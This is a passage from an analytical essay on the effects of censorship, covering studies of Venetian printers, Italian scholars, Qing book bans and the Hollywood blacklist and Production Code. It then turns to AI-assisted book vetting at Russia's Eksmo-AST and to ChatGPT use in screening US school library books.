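Because Breen's staff commented on every script, it is hard to separate the changes they demanded from the ones writers made in advance. The two are easier to separate in sixteenth-century Venice, because the censors there worked from published lists and historians can check whether an author was on one.

Venice's government mostly left printers alone until 1547, and the city printed about three-quarters of Italy's books at the time. That year Henry VIII of England died and the Emperor Charles V defeated the German Protestant princes. Venice had been friendly with both the king and the princes. It now needed the pope and the emperor as allies against the Ottomans, so it set up a heresy court to please Rome. Indexes of prohibited books followed, and the first that Venice widely enforced was Pope Paul IV's, in 1559.

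Comino, Galasso and Graziano (2024), in *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, collected the output of the city's leading printing families over the century. Some families had published books before 1547 that a later index would ban. Others had done so much less, or not at all. The researchers compared the two groups with a method known as difference-in-differences:

$$\text{effect} = (E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

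Here $E$ is the average output of the exposed printers and $C$ that of the comparison printers. The effect of a plague or paper shortage that hit both groups equally would cancel out. The method assumes that, without the censorship, the two groups' output would have moved in parallel. Nobody can observe that directly, but Comino and colleagues found that their output had not been diverging before 1547.

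After 1559 the exposed printers' output fell by about 50% relative to the others, too much to come only from banned titles they could no longer reprint. This relative fall includes their rivals' growth as well as their own decline. Suppose both groups had been issuing ten editions a year, and the exposed printers dropped to 7.5 while their rivals rose to 12.5. The gap of five editions would be half the starting level, although the exposed printers lost only a quarter of their output. Comino and colleagues found a similar split when they compared both groups with leading German and Swiss publishers. About half of the gap came from the exposed printers' decline and half from their rivals' growth. The comparison is imperfect, since the northern publishers may also have sold books in Italy, and the index could have reduced their sales.

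The Inquisition targeted heresy, but its sharpest effects were on books that weren't religious. Literature in Italian and its dialects suffered more than literature in Latin. Printers exposed to censorship also became less likely to publish contemporary literary authors who were not on any index. This looks like a chilling effect. Printers had to pay for a book months before it earned anything, and a living poet was probably more likely than a classical author like Cicero to be banned the following year.

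Comino and colleagues raise another possible explanation, that a ban may have damaged a printer's reputation, so new authors took their manuscripts elsewhere. Either way, people changed their behaviour over legal books, but the figures don't show whether printers or authors were more afraid.

The exposed firms lost 3.4 percentage points of yearly market share relative to the others and stayed in business for 38 fewer years. Meanwhile, the number of new firms each year rose from 5.5 before 1559 to seven afterwards, especially in the fields the censors targeted most.

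That mixture is why Comino and colleagues think theory alone can't say whether censorship raises or lowers creative output. A ban makes risky books less attractive, which discourages new work. It also removes competing books, which gives publishers more reason to commission safe substitutes. They compare this to the law on dangerous products, where earlier research found that manufacturers facing more legal risk spend more on innovation on average, though a sudden jump in risk can have the opposite effect.

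Which force is stronger depends on the business. In Venice, a printer whose editors and contacts were all in contemporary poetry couldn't easily move to a safer field. The rules kept changing, so he couldn't be sure what was safe, and his past titles counted against him. These obstacles hurt the printers who had been publishing new literature, and their rivals gained the business.

The weakest part of the argument is its definition of an exposed printer. Exposed printers had probably invested in fashionable contemporary writing, and readers may have tired of it after 1559 for reasons unrelated to censorship. Parallel trends before 1547 can't rule that out. But the timing favours censorship as the explanation, because output held up through twelve years of a heresy court and began to fall when an index of banned books with real enforcement arrived.

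### What scholars chose to study

In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) asked what happens when censorship lasts for several generations. They listed scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, counted each scholar's publications in modern library catalogues, and checked the names against the Church's lists of forbidden books. Thomas Dempster, for example, appears as a professor in the old histories of Bologna and Pisa, has editions in WorldCat, a joint catalogue of thousands of libraries, and is on the Church's list.

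In 1470–1539 the median published scholar in Italy had 93 publications, against 53 for Europe as a whole. By 1680–1749 the Italian median had fallen to 27, while the European one was 51. Italy fell behind around the time of the first indexes of banned books, but it also went through wars, plagues and the loss of trade to the Atlantic ports. There is no comparable Italy without papal censorship, so these figures can't show how much of the decline censorship caused.

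The researchers therefore built a structural model, which is a set of equations for how people make decisions. The analyst chooses the numbers in the equations so that the model reproduces the historical record, then runs it again with one thing changed. In this model, each generation of authors draws ideas from the previous generation's books and keeps the best. Some ideas conform to Church teaching and some don't, and printers decide which kind of book is worth printing. When the Church suppresses some of the nonconforming books, the next generation has fewer good ones to draw on. Its nonconforming books are then worse, printers take fewer of them, and nonconforming publishing shrinks further with each generation.

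Blasutto and de la Croix estimate that the Church needed to censor only 18% of nonconforming books to produce a large shift away from nonconforming work. In their simulation, the share of authors doing such work fell from 52% in 1470–1550 to 29% in 1680–1750. They conclude that average log publications per scholar would have been 43% higher without censorship.

The 43% is measured against the actual level, which was therefore 1/1.43, or 70%, of what it would have been without censorship. That is a loss of about 30%, not 43%. Both percentages describe an average of logarithms, which economists use so that a few very prolific authors don't dominate the result, and a 43% rise in that average doesn't mean 43% more publications.

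In Blasutto and de la Croix's model, about half of censorship's effect comes from talented people moving into safe subjects, and the other half from the lost books themselves. People leave the forbidden fields because those fields have become poorer. The main version of the model leaves out self-censorship from fear of persecution, which Blasutto and de la Croix add only as a separate check. If they're right, censorship can steer people away from a subject long after everyone has forgotten why it was dangerous.

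If Italian incomes had held steady instead of falling by about a fifth, publications in the model would have been 12% higher, roughly a quarter of the effect of censorship. But income per head is only a rough proxy for Italy's other troubles. The catalogue count also includes editions published after an author's death, so it partly reflects which scholars later readers cared about.

In the sixteenth century, censored authors were considerably more productive than the others, and the difference shrank over time. This pattern is in the data and doesn't depend on the model. The best scholars may have moved to safer work, or the Church may have changed its targets, and Blasutto and de la Croix allow for both. The direction of their result is believable, but the 43% figure is much less certain because it comes from a simulated country.

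Researchers found a similar lag in China. UC San Diego's *Book bans cast a shadow, but also hold a silver lining* describes how Ruixue Jia, who also co-wrote the Hollywood study, Ying Bai and Jiaojiao Yang studied the titles of more than 160,000 books published between 1662 and 1949. In the late eighteenth century, the imperial government banned over 3,000 books while compiling a vast encyclopedic library, the *Siku Quanshu*. The researchers sorted the titles into 50 subjects and compared the heavily censored subjects with the rest. Publication of books on the censored subjects, including books that nobody had banned, stayed low for decades.

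From the 1840s, as state control weakened, those subjects came back strongly, often through new publishers with different outlooks. So the damage wasn't permanent, though the recovery probably came too late for someone who wanted to write history in 1780. Titles are also limited evidence, because a cautious author could put a dull title on a bold book.

### Hollywood's blacklist

The censors in Venice, Rome and Beijing had lists of books, but Hollywood producers in the early 1950s had no written rule on which political subjects were safe. People there lost work because of what someone said about their politics.

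In 1947 the House Un-American Activities Committee, a committee of Congress, questioned people in the film industry about communism. Ten refused to answer, lost their jobs and went to prison for contempt. On 22 June 1950 a private firm founded by former FBI agents published *Red Channels*, a pamphlet naming 151 people in broadcasting as communists or sympathizers, and from 1951 to 1954 the committee held new, much larger hearings. An accusation carried no legal penalty, and a studio was free to ignore it.

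In *McCarthyism, Media, and Political Repression*, Tan and Wang (2024, revised 2025) matched 119 accused actors with 953 former co-stars of the same sex, similar age, and similar records of work and Oscar nominations before 1950. The two groups' careers followed similar paths until 1950. From then until 1954, the accused actors appeared in about one fewer film or television title a year than their co-stars. The gap peaked in 1954 at 2.15 titles, compared with a sample average of 1.45 a year. It closed by 1957, though it lasted longer for women. Writers' careers suffered more than actors', and nearly all of the actors' lost work was in television.

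Audiences don't seem to have demanded that employers drop accused people. Tan and Wang looked at takings in 26 large cities for films released within six weeks before or after *Red Channels*. Films took about eight weeks to make, so studios had little time to change their casts. Films with accused people in them showed no drop in takings. In a Gallup survey, 85% of filmgoers couldn't identify a witness who had defied the committee. Employers were acting on a backlash they expected. Charles Martin, a radio and television producer, testified in 1954, "We quarantine everybody in the book."

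The box-office test covers only cinemas, but the lost work was in television. A television programme depended on a sponsor who wanted to offend nobody, and a small group of letter-writers could worry him. The fear may therefore have been more realistic in television than the film figures suggest.

Tan and Wang then asked whether the films themselves changed. The American Film Institute's catalogue lists the main subjects of each film, such as class distinction, factory workers and unemployment for Chaplin's *Modern Times*. A language model turned each list into a string of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that similar subjects get similar numbers. The researchers measured how close each film was to a set of known progressive films, which three books on Hollywood's "social problem" pictures all mention, and how close it was to a set of anti-communist films. A film's score is the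 difference:

$$\text{net progressiveness} = P_{\text{sim}} - C_{\text{sim}}$$

The average score fell by about half its usual level between 1950 and 1952, then recovered later in the decade. Leaving out films about communism made little difference, so the drop extended beyond them.

Many film-makers whom nobody had accused quite likely avoided progressive subjects. Albert Maltz, one of the ten who went to prison, believed that this was the whole purpose, and that the accusers destroyed one person to silence a thousand. But a yearly average can't establish this, because it would also fall if the blacklisted writers were the ones who had been writing the progressive films, and Tan and Wang found that the accusers did tend to pick such writers. They list caution among everyone else as one possible explanation and say their data don't let them identify the cause. Better evidence would come from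 following individual writers whom nobody accused to see whether each of them changed subjects after 1950.

In tests of rival explanations, newspaper mentions of McCarthyism tracked the drop in progressive films more closely than mentions of the Cold War did, and the state of the economy fitted poorly. But a single dip in one series will match many possible causes. The Korean War, for example, began three days after *Red Channels* came out. Because the conservative benchmark consists of anti-communist films, a fashion for patriotic or military stories could also lower the scores even if no writer was afraid.

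### Did the works become more alike?

None of the four studies measured how much the works resembled one another, so they don't show whether the works became more similar. An average can change without that happening.

Some of their results suggest that censorship reduced variety. Having fewer women and workers in leading roles narrowed the range of heroes, if most heroes were already well-off men. Venetian printers who had something to fear turned away from new prose, poetry and drama. The move from drama to westerns and action films is harder to interpret. If drama was by far the largest genre, shifting some films out of it would have made Hollywood's mix of genres more even. Audiences might have had more kinds of film to choose from, but with safer content in each.

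The closest thing to a direct measure comes from Sreenivasan (2013), in *Quantitative analysis of the evolution of novelty in cinema through crowdsourced keywords*. IMDb's users tag films with keywords for plot elements, settings and objects. Sreenivasan, a physicist, treated a keyword as surprising if few earlier films had carried it, and gave each film the average surprise of its keywords:

$$N = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{w}\frac{-\log P(w)}{\log n}$$

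Here $k$ is the number of keywords, $P(w)$ is the share of films so far (including this one) that carry keyword $w$, and $n$ is the number of films so far. Take the thousandth film, with three keywords. One has appeared in 500 films and scores 0.10, one has appeared in ten and scores 0.67, and one is new and scores the maximum of 1. The film's novelty is 0.59, which is a typical result. (In practice he used only films with more than ten keywords, so that one odd tag couldn't decide the score.)

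The median film became slightly less novel between 1929 and 1945, and novelty rose in the mid-1960s as the Production Code was collapsing, but the Code may not have caused either change. Sreenivasan dates the decline from 1929, before the Code existed, and attributes it to block booking. The big studios sold their films to theatres in packages, so even a dull film was sure to be shown. The revival in the 1960s also came with a new generation of directors, who would probably have made different films under any rules.

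He also scored pairs of keywords, to catch familiar elements in new combinations. By that measure, films became more different from one another during 1929–45, whereas one would expect the opposite if the Code had been standardising them. Neither series is strong evidence, because users tag popular films much more thoroughly than obscure ones. Still, the case that the Code made films more alike is weaker than the case that it changed what they were about.

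### Did the Code make Hollywood more inventive?

Many people who dislike censorship still think it did Hollywood some good. History Today's *Sex, Violence and Hollywood* argues that the Production Code often "encouraged greatness". The usual reasoning is that a writer who can't show something has to suggest it, which takes more wit, and that audiences enjoy working it out. In Alfred Hitchcock's *Notorious* (1946), Cary Grant and Ingrid Bergman keep breaking off a kiss to murmur about dinner, because the Production Code office objected to long kisses. The scene lasts more than two minutes and is more intimate than one long kiss would have been.

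Maltby supports a milder version of this claim. He regards the Code's administrators as part of the process of making films, not as philistines who interrupted it. The letters support his view, since the staff often proposed fixes along with their objections. But the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Cinema in a Little Mirror* argues that characters in films before 1934 had recognizable money troubles and mixed feelings, and that the Code turned them into "paper dolls".

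The main problem is that both camps argue from favourite films. People still watch *Notorious* but not the hundreds of routine pictures from the same decade that also had the Code's seal, so a list of classics will always make the rules of the period look good. It's also easy to credit the Code with somebody else's idea. The star reporter in *The Front Page* is a man. Howard Hawks made the character a woman for *His Girl Friday*, which is a large part of why people love the remake. Breen's letters about the script dealt instead with gallows, insanity and the word "lousy".

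Almost any comparison of films from before and after 1934 will flatter the Code, because the later filmmakers had more practice with sound. This is true even of remakes, which tell the same story. Warner Bros. filmed *The Maltese Falcon* in 1931 and again in 1941, and nearly everybody prefers the later version. But that version had John Huston, Humphrey Bogart and ten more years of practice with sound behind it. The Los Angeles Review of Books essay concedes that early talking pictures often feel awkward today, with scenes that run on and fade-outs that come before the joke is finished.

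A better test would use Jia and Strömberg's design with a measure of quality or novelty, such as critics' polls, to see whether American films improved more than foreign ones after 1934. Foreign studios were also learning to use sound, so the comparison would remove that part of the improvement. Sreenivasan's figures can't be used for this because he scored only American films.

Where the office's files hold a writer's original scene, the letter objecting to it, and the version that replaced it, a researcher could also show readers both versions without saying which came first, and ask which is better. Readers would presumably prefer the replacement sometimes, and it would be useful to know how often. The test would still leave out the stories that studios dropped or never bought. Until someone tries a test like this, the claim that the Code made Hollywood more inventive rests on a few very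 good scenes.

### Did it matter who did the screening?

Only the Production Code was self-regulatory. In Venice a state court enforced lists that the government and the Church drew up, and the Church ran the censorship of scholars. The blacklist falls somewhere in between, because a committee of Congress and private pressure groups made the accusations and employers punished the accused, without a code or a seal. Tan and Wang borrow the term "outsourced repression" from research on China, where local governments get others to coerce people for them.

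We can't tell from the four studies which regime did the most damage, because they measure different things, such as film scores and editions. But the timing in two of them is comparable. Hollywood published its Code in 1930, and compliance jumped after the studios gave Breen's certificate some force in 1934. Venice set up its heresy court in 1547, and printers cut back after 1559. In both places, the largest measured change came years after the rules were introduced, once breaking them was likely to cost money. Who wrote the rules, studio bosses or priests, seems to have mattered less.

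Under self-regulation, Hollywood producers received a letter from Breen within 72 hours explaining what to fix, while Venetian printers had to guess what the next index would contain. That should have reduced avoidance in Hollywood, and it may have, but the studios still moved out of drama. Even when the rules were clear, arguing about them was still a burden.

The blacklist had the vaguest rules of the four, but accused actors had one fairly reliable way to return to work, which was to cooperate with the committee, usually by naming other people. Those who cooperated lost less work, and Tan and Wang detected no significant difference between them and their co-stars after a year. A producer with a script about a strike had no such procedure. Breen's office still read everything, but its seal did not protect him from the committee.

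## What happened when Russian publishers used AI to vet their books?

Russia's largest publishing group, Eksmo-AST, now puts nearly every manuscript through AI models before publication and has used them to search twenty years of its older books. Meduza's *Russia’s largest publishing group fires employees who refused to censor queer literature* cites estimates that the group publishes between 75% and 90% of the country's fiction. This is the fullest known case of AI screening books before they reach readers. Most of the evidence comes from people with something to protect, namely executives who talked to state media while police were investigating the company and staff who described the work to independent outlets, mostly anonymously.

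### Laws that are hard to obey

Global Voices' *Russia’s hybrid book censorship and propagandistic agenda* (2024) points out that Russia has no equivalent of Glavlit, the Soviet office whose censors read manuscripts and stamped the ones they approved. Publishers have to judge for themselves what is legal, which has become much harder since 2022.

*Pioneer Summer* is a novel about two teenage boys who fall in love at a Soviet summer camp. It was a favourite of teenage girls when the pro-war writer Zakhar Prilepin denounced it in May 2022. He threatened to burn down the office of its publisher, Popcorn Books, and members of parliament then asked state censors to investigate, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *‘Books are at the heart of everything’* (2026). That November the state banned "LGBT propaganda" for adults as well as minors, and Carnegie Endowment (2024) names the novel as the catalyst.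 The Supreme Court later declared a supposed "international LGBT movement" extremist. Anyone who sells a gay love story can now be fined, or imprisoned if prosecutors treat the sale as work for an extremist organization.

Since 1 September 2025 the ban on "drug propaganda" has also covered information on how to make or obtain drugs. Since 1 March 2026 a book that mentions drugs as a justified part of its story needs a warning label, and shops may sell it only sealed in plastic and only to adults. Publications from before August 1990 are exempt. Fines run up to 1.5 million roubles (about $20,000), according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Platforms Label Pushkin, Gogol Classics Under ‘Drug Propaganda’ Law* (2026), and repeat offenders can go to prison for two years.

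Nobody can reliably tell a mention of drugs or LGBT topics from propaganda. The literary critic Galina Yuzefovich (2026), in *Kremlin's Wartime Censorship Could Prove Fatal for Russia's Beleaguered Book Industry*, describes panic among publishers. She estimates that the LGBT law affected hundreds of titles and that the drug law has affected at least tens of thousands. The Interior Ministry's drug-control department made matters worse by sending the industry a glossary of roughly 800 slang words to keep out of print.

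The Russian Book Union, an association of leading publishers and libraries, had already created an expert centre in 2024 to give opinions on doubtful titles. The centre's members include the state media regulator Roskomnadzor, state-backed military and historical societies, and Orthodox, Jewish and Muslim clergy, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Creates Book Censorship Body* (2024). Publishers can ignore its advice, but AST, one half of the group, followed it at once and suspended sales of books by James Baldwin, Michael Cunningham and Vladimir Sorokin.

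### The arrests

In May 2025 police raided the homes and offices of current and former Eksmo-AST employees and arrested about a dozen people. Three of them had worked on books from Popcorn and its sister imprint Individuum, both of which Eksmo-AST had bought in 2023, and prosecutors charged them with involvement in an extremist organization. After a year under house arrest the three made deals with prosecutors, gave evidence against senior managers and received suspended sentences. Police briefly detained Eksmo's chief executive, Yevgeny Kapyev, in the spring of 2026, and the case was still open that August.

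Eksmo denies any part in the offences. ПРАЙМ's *"Эксмо" ужесточило контроль за продукцией на фоне дела Popcorn Books* (2026) reports that the company says it drew its conclusions and tightened controls at every level. Eksmo's managers had seen colleagues arrested, whereas Hollywood's studios submitted to Breen under threat of a fine that nobody ever collected.

### How the software works

In September 2025 Vladimir Grigoryev, an official at the Digital Development Ministry, announced a state AI program that publishers could run on a book before publication. Meduza's *Russian authorities create AI tool to censor books for ‘drug propaganda’* reports his assurance that it would flag only instructions for making, finding or distributing drugs. The Book Union described a broader Roskomnadzor system that scans files within a day and returns either a list of quotations mentioning drugs or a notice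 that it found none. The Book Union's description covers far more books and is closer to the labelling rule.

Eksmo-AST built a more elaborate system, which Kapyev described to the state news agency РИА Новости in *В "Эксмо" назвали критерии проверки книг с помощью ИИ* (2026). Software cuts the text into fragments, and three specialized programs check them, one for sex, one for drugs and one for extremism. Other programs look for LGBT themes, paedophilia, the "childfree" idea of choosing not to have children, swearing, criticism of the army, and mentions of banned organizations or of people the state has labelled "foreign agents". A second-level program removes obvious false alarms. The rest goes to the most expensive models, which are trained on current law and court decisions and classify the violation before an editor makes a decision.

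Kapyev's list has nine subjects, or ten if foreign agents and banned organizations count separately. A count of ten would match the "10 criteria" that the group's president, Oleg Novikov, mentioned to state television in July 2026 without naming them all.

Because the system checks a book in fragments, it may miss context, such as the later chapters that put right the dealer's speech in *Low Water*. Kapyev didn't mention any step at which a model considers the whole book. The system is also meant to flag anything with the slightest risk. According to Kim's *Neural network found Dragunsky's last name to be drug propaganda*, Kapyev told the Russian business outlet RBC that Eksmo had made the system as sensitive as possible. It flagged books by Denis Dragunsky because his surname begins like the English word "drug", much as a crude word list might catch "heroine". Dragunsky observed that historical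 novels about dragoons could be next. The next section covers how often models make such mistakes.

The Insider's *In Putin's bad book* describes a similar system at a major publishing house. An editor whom the outlet calls Anna must upload each text and receive a summary of the problem passages before she can submit the manuscript for publication. At first the tool looked only for LGBT content, but the publisher later added drugs, pornography, childfree ideas and paedophilia. It often malfunctions, so department heads meet every week to argue about disputed passages. The editors then negotiate cuts with the author, and the publisher drops the book if the author refuses.

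Anna's employer also had its editors sign a document accepting liability for what they publish. That liability matters more than who formally makes the decision, because an editor who clears a flagged passage takes a personal risk and gets nothing in return, while cutting it will at worst annoy the author.

### What the published figures leave out

Eksmo-AST has published two sets of figures. The Insider's *Russia’s largest publishing group Eksmo-AST fires employees* gives both.

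| | April 2026 (press service) | July 2026 (Novikov) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted checks | Over 45,000 | No separate figure |
| Internal reviews | 5,000 besides the AI-assisted checks | About 20,000 |
| Reviews by outside experts | 530 | 600 |

The external figures are consistent if both are running totals, but the internal ones don't match in any obvious way. Novikov's 20,000 might be April's 5,000 plus three busy months of checks, or it might be a number of books while the April figure was a number of checks. Neither statement defines a check. Russian publishers issued 100,374 titles in 2025, 21,770 of them fiction, according to an official report by Гнездилова, Зорина and colleagues (2026), in *Книжный рынок России*. So the 45,000 checks almost certainly include a large part of the back catalogue, or several passes over the same text.

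The more serious gap is that the company has not said how many texts the software flagged, how often editors overruled it, or how many books they cut, relabelled or withdrew. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot calculate a false positive rate or tell whether the editors are making their own decisions or mostly accepting the software's. Even the Comics Code office, in a publicity exercise, told the public how many stories it had rejected and how many drawings it had made publishers replace.

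### Which changes involved a model?

The clearest case emerged in early 2026, when Viktor Kovylin, who edits the popular-science journal *Batrachospermum*, revealed that a publisher wanted cuts in a book his team had translated about the sex lives of animals. The publisher argued that describing same-sex behaviour or hermaphrodites without disgust or criticism amounted to propaganda. It also objected to mentions of organs other than penises and vaginas, including the modified arm that a male octopus uses to transfer sperm. Kovylin said the publisher had used AI for its legal analysis, and that his team would have to contest the decision or rewrite "half the book". He didn't name the publisher, but Novaya Gazeta Europe thinks it was probably part of Eksmo-AST, which had published all the journal's earlier books.

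*'It's mostly whining'* (Safonova, 2025), an investigation of Russian publishing, describes an AI model that reported a possible breach of the LGBT law because a text paid particular attention to men's looks and had hardly any women in it. Many novels about war or the sea would be suspect by that standard. The publishing insider who described the case said that with such an approach "you can find anything you want".

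The link to a model is weaker for the rest. Eksmo's press service reported in April that the company's checks had found potentially banned content in medical literature, biology textbooks, art albums and biographies. About nine in ten of those checks used AI, so it probably contributed to most of these findings, but the company didn't separate the AI-assisted findings from the others.

Warning labels about drugs appeared on online listings for Pushkin's poems, Gogol's "The Nose" and Turgenev's *Fathers and Sons*. None of these was on the Book Union's list of books to label, and a senior lawmaker had promised that the classics would be safe. The outlet Verstka, which found the labels, suggested that a stray mention of a drug in the text or an error in automated classification might have caused them, but Meduza's *Russian e-book platforms attach drug-harm labels to works by Pushkin* calls the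 reason unclear. Similar labels turned up on *The Hobbit*, *Peter Pan* and "The Three Little Pigs". Meduza's *Russian e-book platforms add drug-use warnings to classic books* (2026) reports that the e-book platform LitRes admitted these were mistakes and blamed most of them on data from rights holders. Nobody has shown whether the rights holders used software to produce that data.

No account mentions AI in LitRes's much larger decision to make about 4,500 titles unavailable as a precaution, or in the staff departures from Eksmo-AST. Novikov told state television that some employees had resigned and that the company had fired others who weren't ready to meet the legal requirements. Those who left objected to the rules or to carrying them out. Anna recalls several colleagues resigning after management told editors to accept the new duties or go.

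Authors' self-censorship also began without AI. After the 2022 law, Roskomnadzor ordered Ficbook, a site where amateurs publish fiction, to remove stories about same-sex couples. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Censory overload* reports that the site warned its authors, and many deleted their texts or restricted access to them. Others now avoid the subject. One of Safonova's sources expects writers to produce books that an algorithm can't flag but readers still understand. That's plausible, given how Hollywood's writers treated Breen, but the source wasn't optimistic about writing that way.

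### Why publishers withdraw legal books

LitRes's director, Sergey Anuryev, accepted that many of the 4,500 titles didn't directly break the law, and he didn't expect a "wave of fines". Withdrawing them can still make business sense. Suppose that a title will earn its publisher another 1,000 roubles, and that a court would impose a fine of 100,000 roubles if it objected to the book. If *p* is the chance of a fine, withdrawing the book pays when

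$$p \times 100{,}000 > 1{,}000, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > 1\%$$

Now suppose software flags 200 such titles, and courts would eventually punish the publisher over four of them, a 2% chance for each. Keeping all 200 would earn 200,000 roubles but cost 400,000 in fines, so the publisher withdraws them all, including the 196 that would never have caused trouble.

An editor could try to pick out the four. But if each title takes her three hours at 500 roubles an hour, the review costs 1,500 roubles, more than the book will earn. A best seller with a million roubles still to come is worth both the review and the risk. The pressure therefore falls on slow sellers. A source close to Eksmo-AST described roughly this to Safonova, saying that if few copies of a doubtful book remain and they are selling out, the group doesn't print more.

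Actual fines can be much larger. Courts fined the Moscow bookshop Falanster and the St Petersburg shop Podpisnye Izdaniya 800,000 roubles each over LGBT content. At a margin of 1,000 roubles, withdrawing a book is worthwhile once the chance of a fine that size exceeds one in 800.

The calculation leaves out factors that would change the answer. Falanster's loyal customers bought enough books in a weekend to cover its fine, and a shop that removes risky titles might lose such customers. But keeping those titles could lead to prison, which no profit margin can offset.

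### What the law did and what the software added

Much of the damage came before publishers began using AI. In February 2024 the online marketplace Megamarket pulled 252 titles over the LGBT law, including one by Dostoevsky. Anna dates the first censorship orders from her management to about the same time. In one novel, the heroine's gay friend was rewritten at the last moment as a "MILF hunter". Eksmo-AST was still experimenting with AI in the autumn of 2025, and AST began using it on published books only that November. By then the raids had led to the withdrawal of another 153 titles from shops, mostly by the publishers.

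The models allowed a search that no staff could have done by hand, as Novikov said in an interview reported in *Президент "Эксмо-АСТ" рассказал, как проверяют книги перед публикацией* (Мулько, 2026). The drug law applies even to books that have been on sale for decades, and the group had to consider everything it had published in twenty years. Software could read all of it within months.

AI vetting took away a protection that old books used to have, because hardly anyone examined them. AST recalled Stephen King's *It* in November 2025 after a complaint. AST's chief executive, Tatyana Gorskaya, noted that the novel had been in print in Russia for decades and that no one had looked at it in detail for a long time, according to The Insider's *Russian publisher AST begins using AI to flag “LGBT propaganda” in books*. A person found the problem in that case, but the group can now search for such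 passages without waiting for a complaint. In the arithmetic above, a publisher might put the chance of a fine for an old novel at one in a thousand and leave it alone. Even if the book and the law stay the same, that estimate may rise past 1% once a model has listed six passages about morphine.

Searching books also became far cheaper than judging what the searches found. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russia Is Turning Its Book Industry into a Field of Total Censorship* (2025) puts an AI check at 20 to 30 roubles per book and the editors' checking time at 2 to 3 billion roubles a year. It attributes the spending to an announcement by Eksmo-AST, but the Service has an obvious interest in making the harm look large. If the figures are roughly right, all 45,000 AI-assisted checks cost under 1.4 million roubles in computing, less than a thousandth of the cost of the editors'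 time. According to Yuzefovich, AI sped up the hunt for drug references and found so many that the people judging them couldn't keep up, and publishers at first halted sales of a wide range of books.

The software may not have increased the number of books that disappeared. Small shops that check by hand often remove books in bulk. One independent bookshop took down everything from Kolonna Publications, which publishes William S. Burroughs and Georges Bataille, because some titles were certainly illegal to sell and staff couldn't vouch for the rest. A tool that flags specific pages at least makes it possible to keep the rest of a book.

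A proper test would compare publishers that use AI with similar ones that don't, before and after they adopted it, as Comino and colleagues did with exposed and unexposed printers in Venice. Nobody seems to have done this. National output figures are little help. The number of titles fell by only 2.8% in 2025 and fiction by 1.2%, but those figures mostly predate both the widespread use of AI and the labelling rule. Translations fell by 11%, but some foreign rights holders had left Russia for other reasons.

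### The case for vetting, and what a clearance is worth

Publishers argue that vetting lets them fix a book and keep it on sale. If the review of *It* found serious violations, Gorskaya planned to ask the rights holder for permission to edit the text. Anna's managers told staff that the checks would protect the company from later trouble. Anton Naumlyuk, a journalist who used to own a bookshop, also thinks a censored book is better than none, because the author still gets an advance and the shops still earn money. He was discussing books such as AST's biography of the film director Pier Paolo Pasolini, which appeared with about a fifth of its text blacked out. Readers can at least see from the black bars that something is missing, and enthusiasts post the lost passages online, but readers of the novel with the rewritten friend have no way of knowing that it was changed.

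The defence is partly convincing in a country where the alternative may be prosecution, but it fails when the author won't agree. The publisher Loft had a cover ready for Roxy Dunn's *As Young As This* and bloggers promoting it, but the rights holder forbade cuts and the book never came out. The defence also depends on vetted books being safe to sell. In March 2026 the co-founder of the St Petersburg bookshop Vse Svobodny was fined 50,000 roubles for selling Fredrik Backman's *Beartown*, although the Book Union's experts had found nothing illegal in it. The comics seal at least reassured wholesalers, but police and courts can disregard the Book Union's opinion.

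The Digital Development Ministry is drafting a bill to give the expert centre's findings the status of an official state assessment, according to Аргументы Недели's *Книги протянут через игольное ушко цензуры* (2026). If courts respected that status, publishers with a clearance would be less likely to be fined, and fewer would need to withdraw books as a precaution. The bill would also give Russia something much closer to a censorship office, which it has lacked since Glavlit. Novikov, who first proposed the single centre, cited Zakhar Prilepin's guide to recent literature as a book in need of rescue. It discusses authors who have since become "foreign agents", and libraries, shops and online marketplaces won't take it.

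## How well do models judge whether a book or film breaks a rule?

Eksmo-AST has never said how often its software was wrong, so the Russian case can't show how well models judge books. American school libraries provide some evidence, because several districts have used AI to help decide which published books pupils may borrow, and public-records requests have revealed some of the results. Film ratings provide better evidence, because official classifiers have already rated thousands of films and researchers can compare a model's ratings with theirs.

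### Fifty titles in Iowa

In 2023 Iowa told schools to remove books containing "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act". The Mason City school district listed books that people often ask schools or libraries to remove, and an administrator asked ChatGPT whether books on the list contained such material. According to the *AI Harm Report* (2023) by EPIC, a privacy group, she asked about 50 titles and the district removed 19. The Intercept reports that the removed books included Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and Khaled Hosseini's *The Kite Runner*.

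The administrator, Bridgette Exman, said that staff had more important things to do than protect children from books, and that "our goal here really is a defensible process". She has a point, since campaigners elsewhere had already objected to most of these books and the district kept 31 of them.

K-12 Dive, an education news site, reports that ChatGPT wrongly identified three books, citing the Brennan Center, a legal institute that opposes this use of AI. If all three were among the 19 removed books, about one removal in six was a mistake even by the law's standard.

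The answers also changed from one attempt to the next. When *Popular Science* asked about *The Kite Runner*, ChatGPT first said the novel had "little to no explicit sexual content", and later that it "does contain a description of a sexual assault". Both descriptions are fair, but only the second would lead to the book's removal.

EPIC asked ChatGPT about ten classics. It counts ChatGPT's answer that *To Kill a Mockingbird* includes no sex act as an error, since the plot centers on a rape trial. But the accusation in the novel is false, and the reader learns of the supposed rape only through testimony. Whether a false accusation of rape counts as a description of a sex act is a legal question, and ChatGPT's answer was at least arguable. The other error was clear, because ChatGPT invented an author for a real book.

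In all of these tests, ChatGPT had only the novels' titles, and it answered from whatever its training had included about them, such as reviews, study guides and news stories.

### A scanner that flagged more each time

Texas's Senate Bill 13, in force since September 2025, bars "indecent" and "profane" material from school libraries and requires school boards to approve purchases. In Pearland, near Houston, ChatGPT flagged 57 books, including a graphic adaptation of *Lord of the Flies*, according to beSpacific's *Texas schools are using AI to screen library books*. Three other districts confirmed they also used AI.

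One of the three was New Braunfels, near San Antonio, where the board shut the middle and high school libraries in October 2025 to review the collection and reopened them after protests. Amanda Hunt, then the lead librarian for those schools, described the year to Strong in *An Interview with Librarian Amanda Hunt, Part 1*. The district tried a tool that one of its technicians had made from the wording of the law, then a commercial product called Bookmarked, then another called Luma. Hunt says all three tools made mistakes no matter how much staff adjusted them, and seemed to rely on Amazon and Goodreads reviews. *Wonder*, a children's novel by R. J. Palacio, was among the books they flagged.

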